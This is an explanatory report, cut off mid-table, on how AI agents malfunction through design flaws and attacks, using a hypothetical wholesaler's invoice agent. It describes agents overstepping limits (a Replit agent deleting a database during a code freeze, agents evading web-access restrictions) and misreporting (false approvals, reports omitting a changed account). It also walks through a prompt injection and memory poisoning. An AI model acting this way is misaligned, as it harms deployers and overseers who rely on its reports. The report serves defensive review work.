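# Why AI Agents Malfunction and Why the Failures Are Hard to Detect

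## What an AI agent is and when it has malfunctioned

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal, with little human supervision. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write code, process documents and make payments. An agent malfunctions when it departs from what its user or deployer (the organisation that operates it) intended and authorised. Bad design can cause this, and so can an outsider who plants instructions in the material the agent reads. The people who rely on the agent may not notice for weeks.

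A hypothetical wholesaler uses an agent to handle 500 supplier invoices each working day. The agent reads suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to an order, updates a supplier's bank details when they change, and schedules payment. The accounts clerks who used to do this by hand now read the agent's reports.

### The agent loop

An agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email or move money itself, so the agent uses tools, which are outside programs or services it can call. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that the model outputs a tool call with the details filled in, and the surrounding system executes the call and holds the passwords and keys. This surrounding software is called the scaffolding, though some writers call all or part of it the harness.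 It gives the model prompts, memory, tools and a loop in which to act. Some tools only gather information, such as one that reads an email. Others have side effects, and *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, gives the example of a bank transfer.

A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from instruction to final report. Suppose a packaging supplier sends the wholesaler an invoice for £6,200. A correct run looks like this:

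1. The scaffolding assembles the context, which holds the agent's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the task of processing this invoice. It passes all of this to the model.
2. The model outputs a call to the mail tool. The scaffolding executes the call and adds the email and the invoice to the context.
3. The model reads the longer context and outputs a call to the order database, which returns an order for 400 cartons at £15.50 each. The amounts agree.
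4. The model outputs a call to the supplier database. The account number on file is the same as the one on the invoice, so the record needs no update.
5. The model outputs a call that schedules the payment for Friday, and the payment system returns a confirmation.
6. The model makes no further call and writes its report: "Matched invoice to order. Scheduled payment of £6,200 for Friday."

This takes very little code. The complete loop of a research prototype, printed in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), is 18 lines long. The loop ends when the model gives a final response, or with an error when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. A final response therefore means only that the model has stopped calling tools, and somebody has to check separately whether the work is right.

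*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent from a single prompt by this cycle of planning, acting and observing. The report uses "planning" to mean only that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person had written it. It also lists ways in which language models are unreliable that differ from human ones: fabricating answers, losing track of the task over a long context, being sensitive to small changes in wording, and misstating confidence. The cycle makes such errors worse because the output of one step becomes the input of the next. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and then uses it to reorder far too much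 or too little.

### Who can see what

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the parties around an agent. Developers train the model or build other parts of the system, such as the scaffolding. The deployer operates the agent and offers it to users. The user gives it instructions, and a tool provider maintains an outside service that the agent calls. In the invoice case, the wholesaler is the deployer and its clerks are the users. An AI company and a software firm are the developers, and the tool providers include the wholesaler's bank. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

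The deployer can see the most because it runs the system and handles the agent's inputs and outputs, though Chan and colleagues note that it may choose not to collect or store the inputs to protect users' privacy. A tool provider sees only the traffic with its own service. The bank, for example, receives a well-formed payment order from an authorised customer but doesn't see the email that led to it.

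Developers and deployers also each have only a partial view of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to configure their own agents, and concluded that the finished agent is a joint product that neither side fully controls or sees. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

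Products differ in how much of an agent's work they show users. Of the 30 widely used agents in the index, 10 show detailed traces of their actions along with the model's reasoning, and 6 show a summary of the reasoning without details of tool calls. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs. They worked from documents and demonstrations and did not test the products, so some agents may show more. Still, the clerk may see only two sentences even when the deployer has a full trace, which is the ordered record of one run within the stored activity log.

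*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a person delegates work to someone who knows more about how the work is going. The usual remedy is to monitor the delegate, but Kolt doubts that monitoring will work as well on systems that make decisions people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

### What counts as a malfunction

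An agent's action must be both intended and authorised. IMDA separates erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date, from unauthorised ones, such as proceeding without an approval that company policy requires. If the wholesaler's rules require a manager's approval for payments above £5,000 and the agent pays the right supplier £6,200 without it, the agent has malfunctioned, even though nobody has lost money. If a clerk deliberately orders the agent to pay a poor supplier and it does so, it has not malfunctioned.

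A malfunction does not have to cause harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which does require harm and lists malfunction as one possible cause. Many malfunctions will never become incidents, and people can learn from those without anyone being harmed.

People leave much of what they intend unsaid. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment, and asks whether any platform will do and how often the agent must ask for consent. Likewise, nobody at the wholesaler wrote down that an email alone is not enough reason to change a bank account, though any clerk would have said so if asked. Deciding whether an agent has malfunctioned sometimes requires working out these unstated limits, and reasonable people will disagree about the borderline ones.

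The following run is a clear case of malfunction. An attacker with access to the packaging supplier's mailbox intercepts the £6,200 invoice. He sends on a copy from an address that differs from the supplier's by one letter, with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking for its record to be updated before payment. The first three steps go as before. At the fourth, the account number on the invoice differs from the one on file. The agent's standing instructions are to keep supplier details current, so the model outputs a call that overwrites the old number, and the supplier database accepts it. The agent then schedules the payment to the attacker's account and reports: "Matched invoice to order. Scheduled payment of £6,200 for Friday."

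This report is identical to the one from the correct run. Every statement in it is true, but it omits the one fact that matters.

### How design flaws and attacks overlap

A design flaw is a fault in the model, scaffolding, tools, permissions or instructions that can cause malfunction without an attacker. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the agent malfunction. The attack on the wholesaler is a prompt injection, which places instructions in the agent's input so that the agent follows the attacker. The supplier goes unpaid only because there is both an attacker and a design flaw, the agent's permission to overwrite bank details based on an email alone.

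The permission alone could also cause the damage. A genuine supplier might send an invoice whose footer lists a sister company's account number, and the agent might copy that number into the record. Ezell and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which an agent with remote access to a user's machine made unintended changes and left the computer unusable, with no attacker involved. They also cite an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot in which testers extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge by sending an email containing malicious instructions.

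In their own framework, a single failure can fall under several headings. When an injection leads an agent to leak data, weak input screening is a system factor and the malicious web page is a contextual factor. They concede that the line between system and context sometimes blurs, and they use the categories mainly to find remedies. They list excessive tool access as a problem because an attacker can exploit it. Government security agencies take a similar view. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on agents with counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance warns that components from outside suppliers can have more privileges than intended, which a malicious actor can use to take unauthorised actions. ASIS International,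 a security industry association, quotes its conclusion that greater autonomy amplifies the effect of design flaws and misconfigurations.

Attacks and flaws are useful to separate as causes, even though every successful attack arguably reveals a flaw. Without an attacker, a flaw affects whichever invoices happen to trigger it. An attacker can pick a large invoice and write the email so that the resulting report looks ordinary, so a low error rate on normal invoices is poor evidence of what happens under attack. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame only the attacker. If the wholesaler treats the £6,200 only as fraud, the permission stays in place, and another attacker or a confusing footer could lead the agent to misuse it again.

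### The argument about overreliance

Chan and colleagues argue that agents need watching. As agents improve, hiring a person for the same job becomes relatively slower and more expensive, so individuals and institutions may come to rely on agents even for high-stakes work such as dealing with the financial or legal system. Those agents may malfunction because of design flaws or attacks, and users may not notice right away, especially if they lack expertise in the task. Stopping an agent may also be difficult if that would set off further failures or put the user at a competitive disadvantage. Chan and colleagues conclude that, at minimum, societies need information about how much people rely on agents and whether that reliance is justified.

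Nearly every step of the argument contains the word "may". The argument is hard to fault as a statement of what is possible, and the invoice case alone illustrates it. But someone deciding whether to trust an agent needs to know how often each of these things happens, and the evidence for that is uneven.

- **People rely on automation more than it deserves.** Chan and colleagues cite studies from 1995, 1999 and 2004 of people working with automated systems. These predate language-model agents by many years, and whether the effect carries over at the same strength is an empirical question.
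- **Agents will displace people in high-stakes work.** This was a forecast when they made it, at a time when agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks. Reid and colleagues report rapid improvement since late 2024, above all in software engineering, where errors surface quickly. That makes the forecast more plausible, but says little about how widely people rely on agents for payments or legal work.
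- **Agents malfunction through flaws and attacks.** Chan and colleagues cite several works for each cause, and the cases above add to them. What remains open is the rate for a particular agent on a particular task.
- **Users do not notice.** This sentence carries no citation, and the rest of the argument leans on it heavily.
- **Stopping is costly.** They cite a single earlier work. The index bears on a narrower point, whether a stop control exists: 20 of the 30 agents document a way to pause or stop, and 4 run autonomously with no documented stop option. On some business platforms the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

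The claim about noticing also conflates two explanations. Chan and colleagues stress missing expertise, but the wholesaler's clerks know invoices thoroughly and would have stopped at a changed account number if anyone had shown them one. Training or specialist reviewers should help if users lack expertise. But if the information never reaches them, an expert will do no better than a novice until someone changes what the agent's reports contain.

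If the wholesaler stopped the agent, that same morning 500 invoices a day would start going back to clerks who no longer have time for them. A manager who only suspects a malfunction therefore has good reason to let the agent run until someone is sure.

### From fault to containment

A malfunction and its discovery pass through a series of stages. In the invoice case they fall as follows.

| Stage | What it is | In the invoice case |
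|---|---|---|
| Fault | A condition that makes the malfunction possible | From the day of installation, the agent can change bank details on the strength of an email |
| Wrong action | The agent's first departure from what its user or deployer intended and authorised | Monday, 10:14: the agent overwrites the supplier's account number |
| Recorded signal | An entry in some record that would reveal the wrong action to anyone who looked | The same minute: the supplier database stores the old number and the new one |
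| Alert | Something that brings the matter to a person's attention | Monday, four weeks later: the supplier phones to ask for its money |
| Recognition | Someone responsible realises that the agent has malfunctioned | Wednesday of that week, 10:14: a clerk compares the account on the payment with the one in the supplier's contract |
| Containment | People stop further harm and undo what they can | Wednesday, noon: the wholesaler withdraws the agent's permission to edit bank details, asks the bank to recall the money and reviews every other change of account |

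Real cases can skip stages or change their order. A monitor, an automated check on the agent's activity, might block a payment before anyone understands what is wrong with it. People can also receive an alert without recognizing the malfunction. When the supplier first phones, the clerk opens the agent's report, finds the payment listed and replies that the money has gone out. The clerk looks at the account number only two days later, when the supplier insists.

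Detection time is the time from the agent's first wrong action to the moment someone responsible recognises the malfunction. Here it is 30 days, or 22 working days, in which the agent processes another 11,000 invoices with the same permission. It is measured from Monday morning, when the agent changed the record, rather than from the fault, which might have existed for a year without effect, or from Friday's payment, by which time the agent had already gone wrong. This starting point is useful in practice because a clerk who recognised the change within four days could have cancelled the payment and prevented any loss.

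## Checking an agent for design flaws

The wholesaler's agent could overwrite bank details from the day it was installed, so a reviewer could have found that flaw long before an attacker used it. The checks below follow the order in which an agent's parts take effect: its instructions, its tools and permissions, what reaches the model's context, how the agent checks its results and stops, how it hands work to other agents, and the habits the model acquired in training. A reviewer can check much of the instructions and permissions by reading them, but the other parts require test runs on a copy of the system in which payments move no money.

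### The MAST catalogue of failures

Much of the research on agent failures starts from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers systems in which several agents divide a task, though most of its entries apply equally to one agent working alone. Cemri and colleagues developed their labels from traces instead of starting with a list. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Using a language model as a judge made it possible to label more traces. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor Lyzr, reports that the published dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks for building agents. Agreement on 15 traces is encouraging for common failures but is weak evidence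 about rare ones, which may not occur in so small a sample.

Two sets of figures have been published for the share of failures in each category. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 41.77% for specification issues, 36.94% for misalignment between agents and 21.30% for verification, from an analysis of a little over 200 traces. The table below uses the figures in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that diagnose IT outages. Jha and colleagues present them as rates from their own runs, but they match the figures published for MAST, so they are best treated as MAST's. The examples are invented.

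| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeys the task | 11.8% | Schedules payment for today when the task says Friday |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% | An agent meant only to read emails schedules a payment |
| | Repeats steps | 15.7% | Looks up the same order again and again |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | Asks a supplier for an invoice that has already arrived |
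| | Unaware of when to stop | 12.4% | Keeps searching after finding the order |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Resets the conversation | 2.2% | Starts matching again from the first email |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Picks one of two possible orders |
| | Derails from the task | 7.4% | Tidies supplier records instead of matching the invoice |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% | Passes on an invoice without mentioning the new account number |
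| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Pays after a second agent has reported a duplicate |
| | Acts against its stated reasoning | 13.2% | Writes that the amounts differ, then schedules payment |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Stops too early | 6.2% | Reports before scheduling the payment |
| | Verifies incompletely or not at all | 8.2% | Never compares the invoice with the order |
| | Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% | Compares the new account number with the record it has just overwritten |

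MAST defines a failure as a run that doesn't achieve the intended task objectives, which is narrower than malfunction. It would not count a correct payment made without the manager's approval, and none of its 14 modes describes an agent with too much access. The traces are also getting old. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) reused 1,048 of them, all from systems running GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The catalogue is still a useful checklist, but its percentages are a poor forecast for an agent built on a newer model.

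### Instructions

A model has only the text it is given, and it fills any gaps in that text with something plausible. The wholesaler's instruction to keep supplier details current has such a gap.

Small differences in wording can decide whether an agent looks for information it lacks. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents working for different people or organisations had to cooperate or bargain. Each agent had private documents in a sealed workspace and could reach the others only by message. Every task required something that another agent held, but agents often contacted nobody, even when they had a full directory of the others. They were more likely to make contact when the task text explicitly named the documents that others held. In one legal task, an agent reported that an expert report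 had not been provided, but it had never contacted the agent that held the report.

At the wholesaler, a reviewer should therefore be wary of any report that calls a document missing when the trace contains no request for it. An agent that has handled thousands of invoices without asking a clerk anything has probably also been guessing at some of them. The reviewer can test for this by submitting an invoice with no order number when the supplier has two open orders for the same amount. The agent should ask which order applies. If it picks one, the instructions need a rule for ambiguous matches. The reviewer should then repeat the test with the new wording and try it on credit notes too, since a rule that works for orders may not work for them.

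Longer instructions help only up to a point. Jha and colleagues designed a procedure for tracing an outage to its cause and tested two versions with GPT-5.1. In the first, ordinary software controlled the procedure and used the model only to judge one component at a time. The agent found 88.6% of the true causes in at least two of three runs. In the second, the procedure was in the prompt and the model had to follow it unaided, and the figure fell to 2.9%. An important rule, such as the £5,000 approval limit, should be built into the software as well as stated in the prompt.

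### Tools and permissions

An instruction can forbid an action that an agent's permissions still allow. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, which offers an online programming service, deleted a production database without authorisation. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. No attacker was involved. The freeze had not removed the agent's ability to delete the database. The paper concludes that checks on a long task must come before irreversible actions.

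Shekkizhar and colleagues saw the same gap in a simulated software release. A security agent flagged a package as malicious and replied that the release should be blocked. The release agent shipped the software anyway, because the security agent's message could not stop the release.

To check permissions, a reviewer can list the worst result of a single call to each tool and the evidence the scaffolding requires before executing the call. For the wholesaler's supplier database, the worst result is that all future payments to a supplier go to a stranger, and the scaffolding requires no evidence. To fix this, the wholesaler can let the agent propose a change of account and have a clerk confirm it by calling a phone number already on file. The reviewer should then try the forbidden call in the test system to check that the database rejects it, because asking the agent whether it would make the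 call proves nothing.

Excessive permissions rarely cause visible symptoms, since an agent can hold a permission for years without using it. The trace may show calls the task did not need, or more data than necessary leaving the system. Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents pasting whole files, including private contact keys, into messages when the recipient needed only one fact.

Badly described tools are easier to spot because they produce errors. Huang and colleagues labelled local errors in 1,828 traces, and tool calls that failed or returned unusable output were the most common type, at 24.5%. In one case, an agent tried to read an audio file as text. Not all of these errors come from poor descriptions, since a tool can also time out. A description can also mislead an agent into thinking it can't do something it can. One agent in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues reported that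 it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages through another tool. A simple test is to give only the descriptions to a clerk who has never seen the system and ask which tool suits each of ten ordinary tasks. If the clerk can't tell "update supplier" from "update payment details", the model is likely to confuse them too.

### Context

A model's context is limited, so on a long task the scaffolding or the model has to shorten earlier material, often before anyone knows which details will matter. Jha and colleagues identify this as a central weakness of agents that investigate outages. In many runs, the agent never retrieved available evidence pointing to the cause, though the model seldom ignored that evidence once it was in the context.

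The order of material also matters. Jha and colleagues rearranged the investigations so that the agent followed the path from symptom to cause, without adding information. The share of investigations in which most runs reached the right answer rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model. Without this change, the agent tended to keep early wrong conclusions even as contrary evidence came in.

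The opposite problem is too much material in the context. Patel and colleagues describe "context pollution", a term from earlier work by Pan and colleagues, in which irrelevant content corrupts an agent's reasoning. For example, if the scaffolding processes invoices in batches and leaves the previous invoice in the context, the agent might copy that supplier's account number into the next supplier's record. A reviewer would see a value in the trace that appears nowhere in the current email or order. When context is lost, the agent instead asks again for something it has already received, or changes its plan without a reason.

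The wholesaler can test for both by hiding one decisive message, such as a note that the last invoice was a duplicate, in a long thread of supplier emails. The reviewer runs the agent on the thread with that message at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, then with twenty irrelevant emails added. The right action is the same every time. If the agent's action changes with the message's position, a larger context window may not solve the problem. It would be safer to have the scaffolding fetch the order, the contract and any duplicate warnings for each invoice.

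### Checks on results and stopping

Jha and colleagues applied MAST's labels to both failed and successful runs, and incorrect verification distinguished the two groups better than any other label. It appeared in 66% of failed and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Step repetition, the most common label, was frequent in both groups and barely distinguished them.

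Part of that gap may result from how failures are labeled. If an agent confirms a wrong answer and stops, whoever reads the trace will label the verification incorrect because the answer was wrong. The gap is still useful to a reviewer with little time, who should check how the agent confirmed its work before worrying about a few repeated lookups.

Agents seldom check claims against the world unless forced to. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, no agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One agent cited "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" in its conclusion without opening any of the four itself. Verification occurred in these runs only where the software forced it, for example by automatically comparing two results and returning a failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence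 of agents in which the later ones produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantive evidence.

A check also needs an independent source to compare against. At the wholesaler, comparing the invoice's account number with the supplier record is useless if the agent has just copied the number from one to the other. The supplier's signed contract would be an independent source, provided the agent cannot edit it. To test whether the agent confirms its results, a reviewer can set up the test payment system to return "accepted" without storing the payment. An agent that looks up the payment afterwards should report that it is missing, while one that doesn't will report that it has scheduled the payment.

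A separate test should check whether the agent stops when it should. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 documented incidents from agents in use, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. The usual symptoms are a rising bill and a trace full of near-identical calls. Jha and colleagues found no case in which such repetition led to a useful second look at the data; most of it came from calls that had already failed. To test for this, the wholesaler can make the order database time out on every call and count the agent's attempts. After a fixed number, the agent should set the invoice aside and tell a clerk. It should not report success just because it has reached its maximum number of rounds.

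### Handovers between agents

Suppose the wholesaler has one agent read invoices and another schedule payments. Each handover is a new message, and a limit left out of it no longer restrains the receiving agent. "Pay this invoice once a manager has approved it" can become "pay this invoice". Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements when they delegated tasks, which led to unauthorised actions. Agents also acted on approvals that had lapsed. The lead agent often filed its result before the agents it had asked had replied, and this became more common as teams grew.

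False confirmations are harder to notice. In a contract negotiation, one agent reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent on its side found no record of the approval where there should have been one. A clerk reading only the message would have had no reason to doubt it.

A reviewer should list every limit in the original instruction and check that each one appears in the text the next agent receives. The reviewer should also send through an approval that expired the day before, and an invoice that the first agent reports as approved but that has no approval record. The payment agent should refuse both. The most reliable design stores the approval as a record that the payment system looks up itself, so it doesn't matter how the agents paraphrase it.

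Adding agents to check one another has mixed results. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied models debating questions over multiple rounds. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Giving the agents access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The study tested open-weight models answering questions, so the numbers may not apply to agents that make payments. For the wholesaler, access to the contract is probably a better first use of money than a fourth reviewer agent.

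### Tendencies from training

Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the score, which can include behaviour that only coincided with the intended goal. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which trained systems kept their navigation skills after the environment changed, but pursued something that had merely correlated with the reward. An agent trained to finish tasks could similarly learn to produce reports that look finished, or to get around restrictions.

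Shekkizhar and colleagues observed the second of these, although their runs cannot separate the effect of training from that of the scaffolding. When agents could not achieve a goal by permitted means, they sometimes tried to get around their restrictions, including by reaching web services when their web access was supposed to be limited. Teams that lacked a necessary capability could pass a task this way. Shekkizhar and colleagues connect this to recent incidents in which agents entered outside systems without authorisation while pursuing their tasks, including the incident involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

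Scoring an agent only on outcomes will miss such behaviour or reward it. In a simulated dispute over a service contract, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information in reaching it. The wholesaler would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by the number of invoices cleared per day.

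The best test here is an impossible task. The reviewer tells the agent to clear the queue by noon and includes an invoice with no matching order. A file the agent can read contains a dummy administrator login for the order database. The agent should report the invoice as unmatched. Creating an order to fit the invoice would satisfy the measure but defeat its purpose, and using the login would exceed the agent's authority. Both actions would show in the trace and the test database, though the agent might mention neither in its final report.

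### Whether better models remove the flaws

Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not fix every failure in the taxonomy, because systems also fail due to how people organise them. They based this argument on models that are now old, so it needs testing again.

Recent results support much of it. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and none checked other agents' claims unprompted. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, reports inconsistent gains from larger models. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) reports that the leading models in May 2026 scored below 50% on a set of incident-response tasks, although stronger models have appeared since.

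Jha and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they changed the scaffolding but kept the model the same. Their baseline was a common design in which the model decides at each step what to look at next. In the alternative, ordinary software decides where to look and keeps track of the findings. The table shows F1, which combines the share of true causes found with the share of reported causes that were true, counted over the majority of three runs.

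| Model | Model directs the search | Software directs the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.6 | 86.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 92.1 |

The differences across each row support the argument that scaffolding matters. The choice of model also had a large effect, with scores in the first column ranging from 5.7 to 74.3 under the same design. A deployer who swapped GPT-5.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and changed nothing else would have removed most of the failures in this test. Better models therefore do help, and Cemri and colleagues did not claim otherwise.

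A better model cannot change the wholesaler's permissions or supply an approval rule that nobody wrote. It might refuse more often to act on a suspicious email, which would make the flaw less dangerous without removing it. It could also partly fix the missing verification. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe what current agents do by default, and developers could train models to check more. The researchers caution that their tests show which failures occur but not how often, and don't fully separate the effect of a model from that of its scaffolding. For now, a reviewer should assume that the agent will make only the checks that the software enforces.

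### How errors accumulate

A small error rate per step becomes a large one over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. A 50-step task succeeds 60.5% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 95.1% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable. Patel and colleagues calculate that for 100 steps, the figures are 36.6% and 90.5%.

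A single invoice takes only about six steps, so if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the agent processes the invoice without error 99.4% of the time. At 500 invoices a day, an average of about three will still contain an error. That average holds even if errors on different invoices are related, but related errors can cluster. For example, a confusing footer could cause errors in every invoice from one supplier on a single day, followed by a week without any.

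The formula has drawn the objections that errors are not independent and that many can be corrected. The first matters less than it seems. Li and colleagues define *p* as the lowest chance that a step is correct, given that every step before it was correct. The chance of a flawless run is then at least *pⁿ*, even if errors are not independent. Other research they cite found that earlier errors made later ones more likely in some models, while a model that reasons at length before answering stayed relatively stable. This effect begins only after the first error, so it makes recovery harder but does not change the chance of a flawless run.

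The second objection is stronger. Huang and colleagues looked for local errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome, and found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. Where they could classify what happened next, the system corrected or worked around 72.2% of the errors and carried 27.8% forward. Pitre and colleagues found a similar pattern in debates. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained an error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. Failures to recover appeared in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones.

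Huang and colleagues excluded the errors that decided the outcome before counting, so the 72.2% is not the chance that any given error will be harmless. Some of the remaining errors mattered more than the label implies. The researchers replayed failed runs from the point of such an error, once unchanged and once with a correction written by another model. In four of seven set-ups, the correction rescued 23 to 46 percentage points more of the failed runs than the unchanged replay did. The other three showed no clear benefit.

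A flawless run is therefore a stricter standard than most tasks require, and *pⁿ* tends to understate final success where agents can recover. Payments are an exception. An agent can go back after opening the wrong order, but it can't take back money that has left the bank. Li and colleagues use the formula to decide how far apart to place checks. If the wholesaler wants a 95% chance that everything since the last check is correct, it needs a check every 5 steps at 99% accuracy per step, or every 51 steps at 99.9%. In their own example, a task of 100 steps at 95% each would run without error only 0.6% of the time. With a check every 13 steps that corrects 99% of the errors it meets, the risk that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. These numbers are illustrative and hold only if errors can still be corrected at the time of the check, so the wholesaler needs to check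 before Friday's payment.

Patel and colleagues propose running each step several times and taking a vote. They calculate that a vote among five agents would reduce a 5% error rate to 0.11%. This requires the errors to be independent, so the first objection applies fully here. If all five agents read the same forged email and follow the same instruction to keep supplier details current, they will probably agree on the wrong account number.

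### Reliability over repeated runs

An agent can also handle a task correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Jha and colleagues tested a baseline agent running Gemini 3 Flash, the best of their baselines, on each outage more than once. It diagnosed 89% of the outages correctly at least once, 74% in a majority of runs, and only 51% in every run. So for 38% of the outages, its success varied from run to run. Counting only the best run for each outage would make the agent look much more reliable than it is.

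Which figure to use depends on what happens to a wrong answer. If a programmer can test each attempt and discard the bad ones, one success in several attempts may be enough. But the wholesaler pays on the first attempt, so it needs to know the share of invoices that the agent gets right every time.

The length of task an agent can complete depends on the success rate required. Li and colleagues quote figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The model completed half of tasks that take a skilled person about 55 minutes. For a success rate of 80%, the length fell to about 20 minutes. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, but a deployer should still ask which success rate was used for any claim about what an agent can do.

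The wholesaler should therefore run each of its difficult test invoices many times, with the same model, instructions and permissions that it will use in practice, and repeat the tests after changing any of them. Even if every run succeeds, the agent may still fail too often in practice. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure, but at 500 invoices a day it would fail on an average of five invoices a day.

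## Checking where hostile instructions can reach an agent

Running an agent repeatedly on test invoices measures how often it fails by accident. To judge how exposed it is to attack, a reviewer also has to find out who can add text to the model's input and what the agent could do if it followed instructions in that text.

### Why prompt injection works

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, the scaffolding joins the agent's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's email into one sequence. It can label the start of the email, but the label is also just text, and nothing inside the model guarantees that it will treat the email only as information and not as instructions.

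Databases have a similar weakness with a known fix. Programs query many databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into an ordinary field on a web page, and a badly written program pastes it into its own query. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which gives the database engine the command and the value separately, so that the engine never executes the value. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) against expecting the same fix for language models. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model has no separate input for the CV that would ensure it treats the sentence only as data.

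He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. A stranger who can't edit the wholesaler's supplier database can email an agent that can. At worst, an injection therefore lets the attacker do whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools, so the reviewer's list of the worst result for each tool covers attacks as well as accidents.

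An email's wording is a poor guide to whether it is an attack, because genuine suppliers also write to say they have changed banks. Even a model that could reliably tell data from instructions might have updated the packaging supplier's record by following its standing instructions.

### One hostile invoice, step by step

The forged copy of the packaging supplier's invoice passed through these steps:

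1. The email arrived in the invoice mailbox, which accepts mail from anyone. Nothing compared the sender's address, which was wrong by one letter, with the address on file.
2. The scaffolding added the email and the invoice to the context, in the same sequence as the standing instructions.
3. The model output a call to replace the supplier's account number. A genuine change of bank would have produced an identical call.
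4. The supplier database confirmed that the call came from the agent, which had permission, and stored the new number. It received no information about where the agent had found that number.
5. The agent scheduled the payment, and the payment system sent the money to the account on record.

Only the third step depended on how the model responded to the text. Ordinary software could have applied a fixed rule at the first, fourth and fifth steps, such as holding the first payment to any new account until a clerk has checked it. A rule about the sender's address would have stopped this email, but the attacker also had access to the supplier's real mailbox and could have sent one from there. The rules at the later steps would have stopped the attack in either case.

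Suppose the agent also keeps notes on each supplier for later runs, and it noted the packaging supplier's move to a new bank. A month later, a clerk discovers the fraud and restores the old account number, but nobody deletes the note or removes the agent's permission to change the record. When the supplier's next genuine invoice shows the old number, the agent reads its note, treats that number as out of date and may change the record back to the fraudulent one. This is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false facts or instructions in the memory an agent keeps between runs. A single email can affect later runs this way, and a clerk who reads the trace of the second run will find no hostile email there.

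### Entry points to check

An attacker can use any text or image that reaches the model's context. The table lists the main routes.

| Entry point | Who can put content there | What to check at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Clerks, and anyone who can pose as one | Whether the agent identifies clerks by a login or only by a displayed name |
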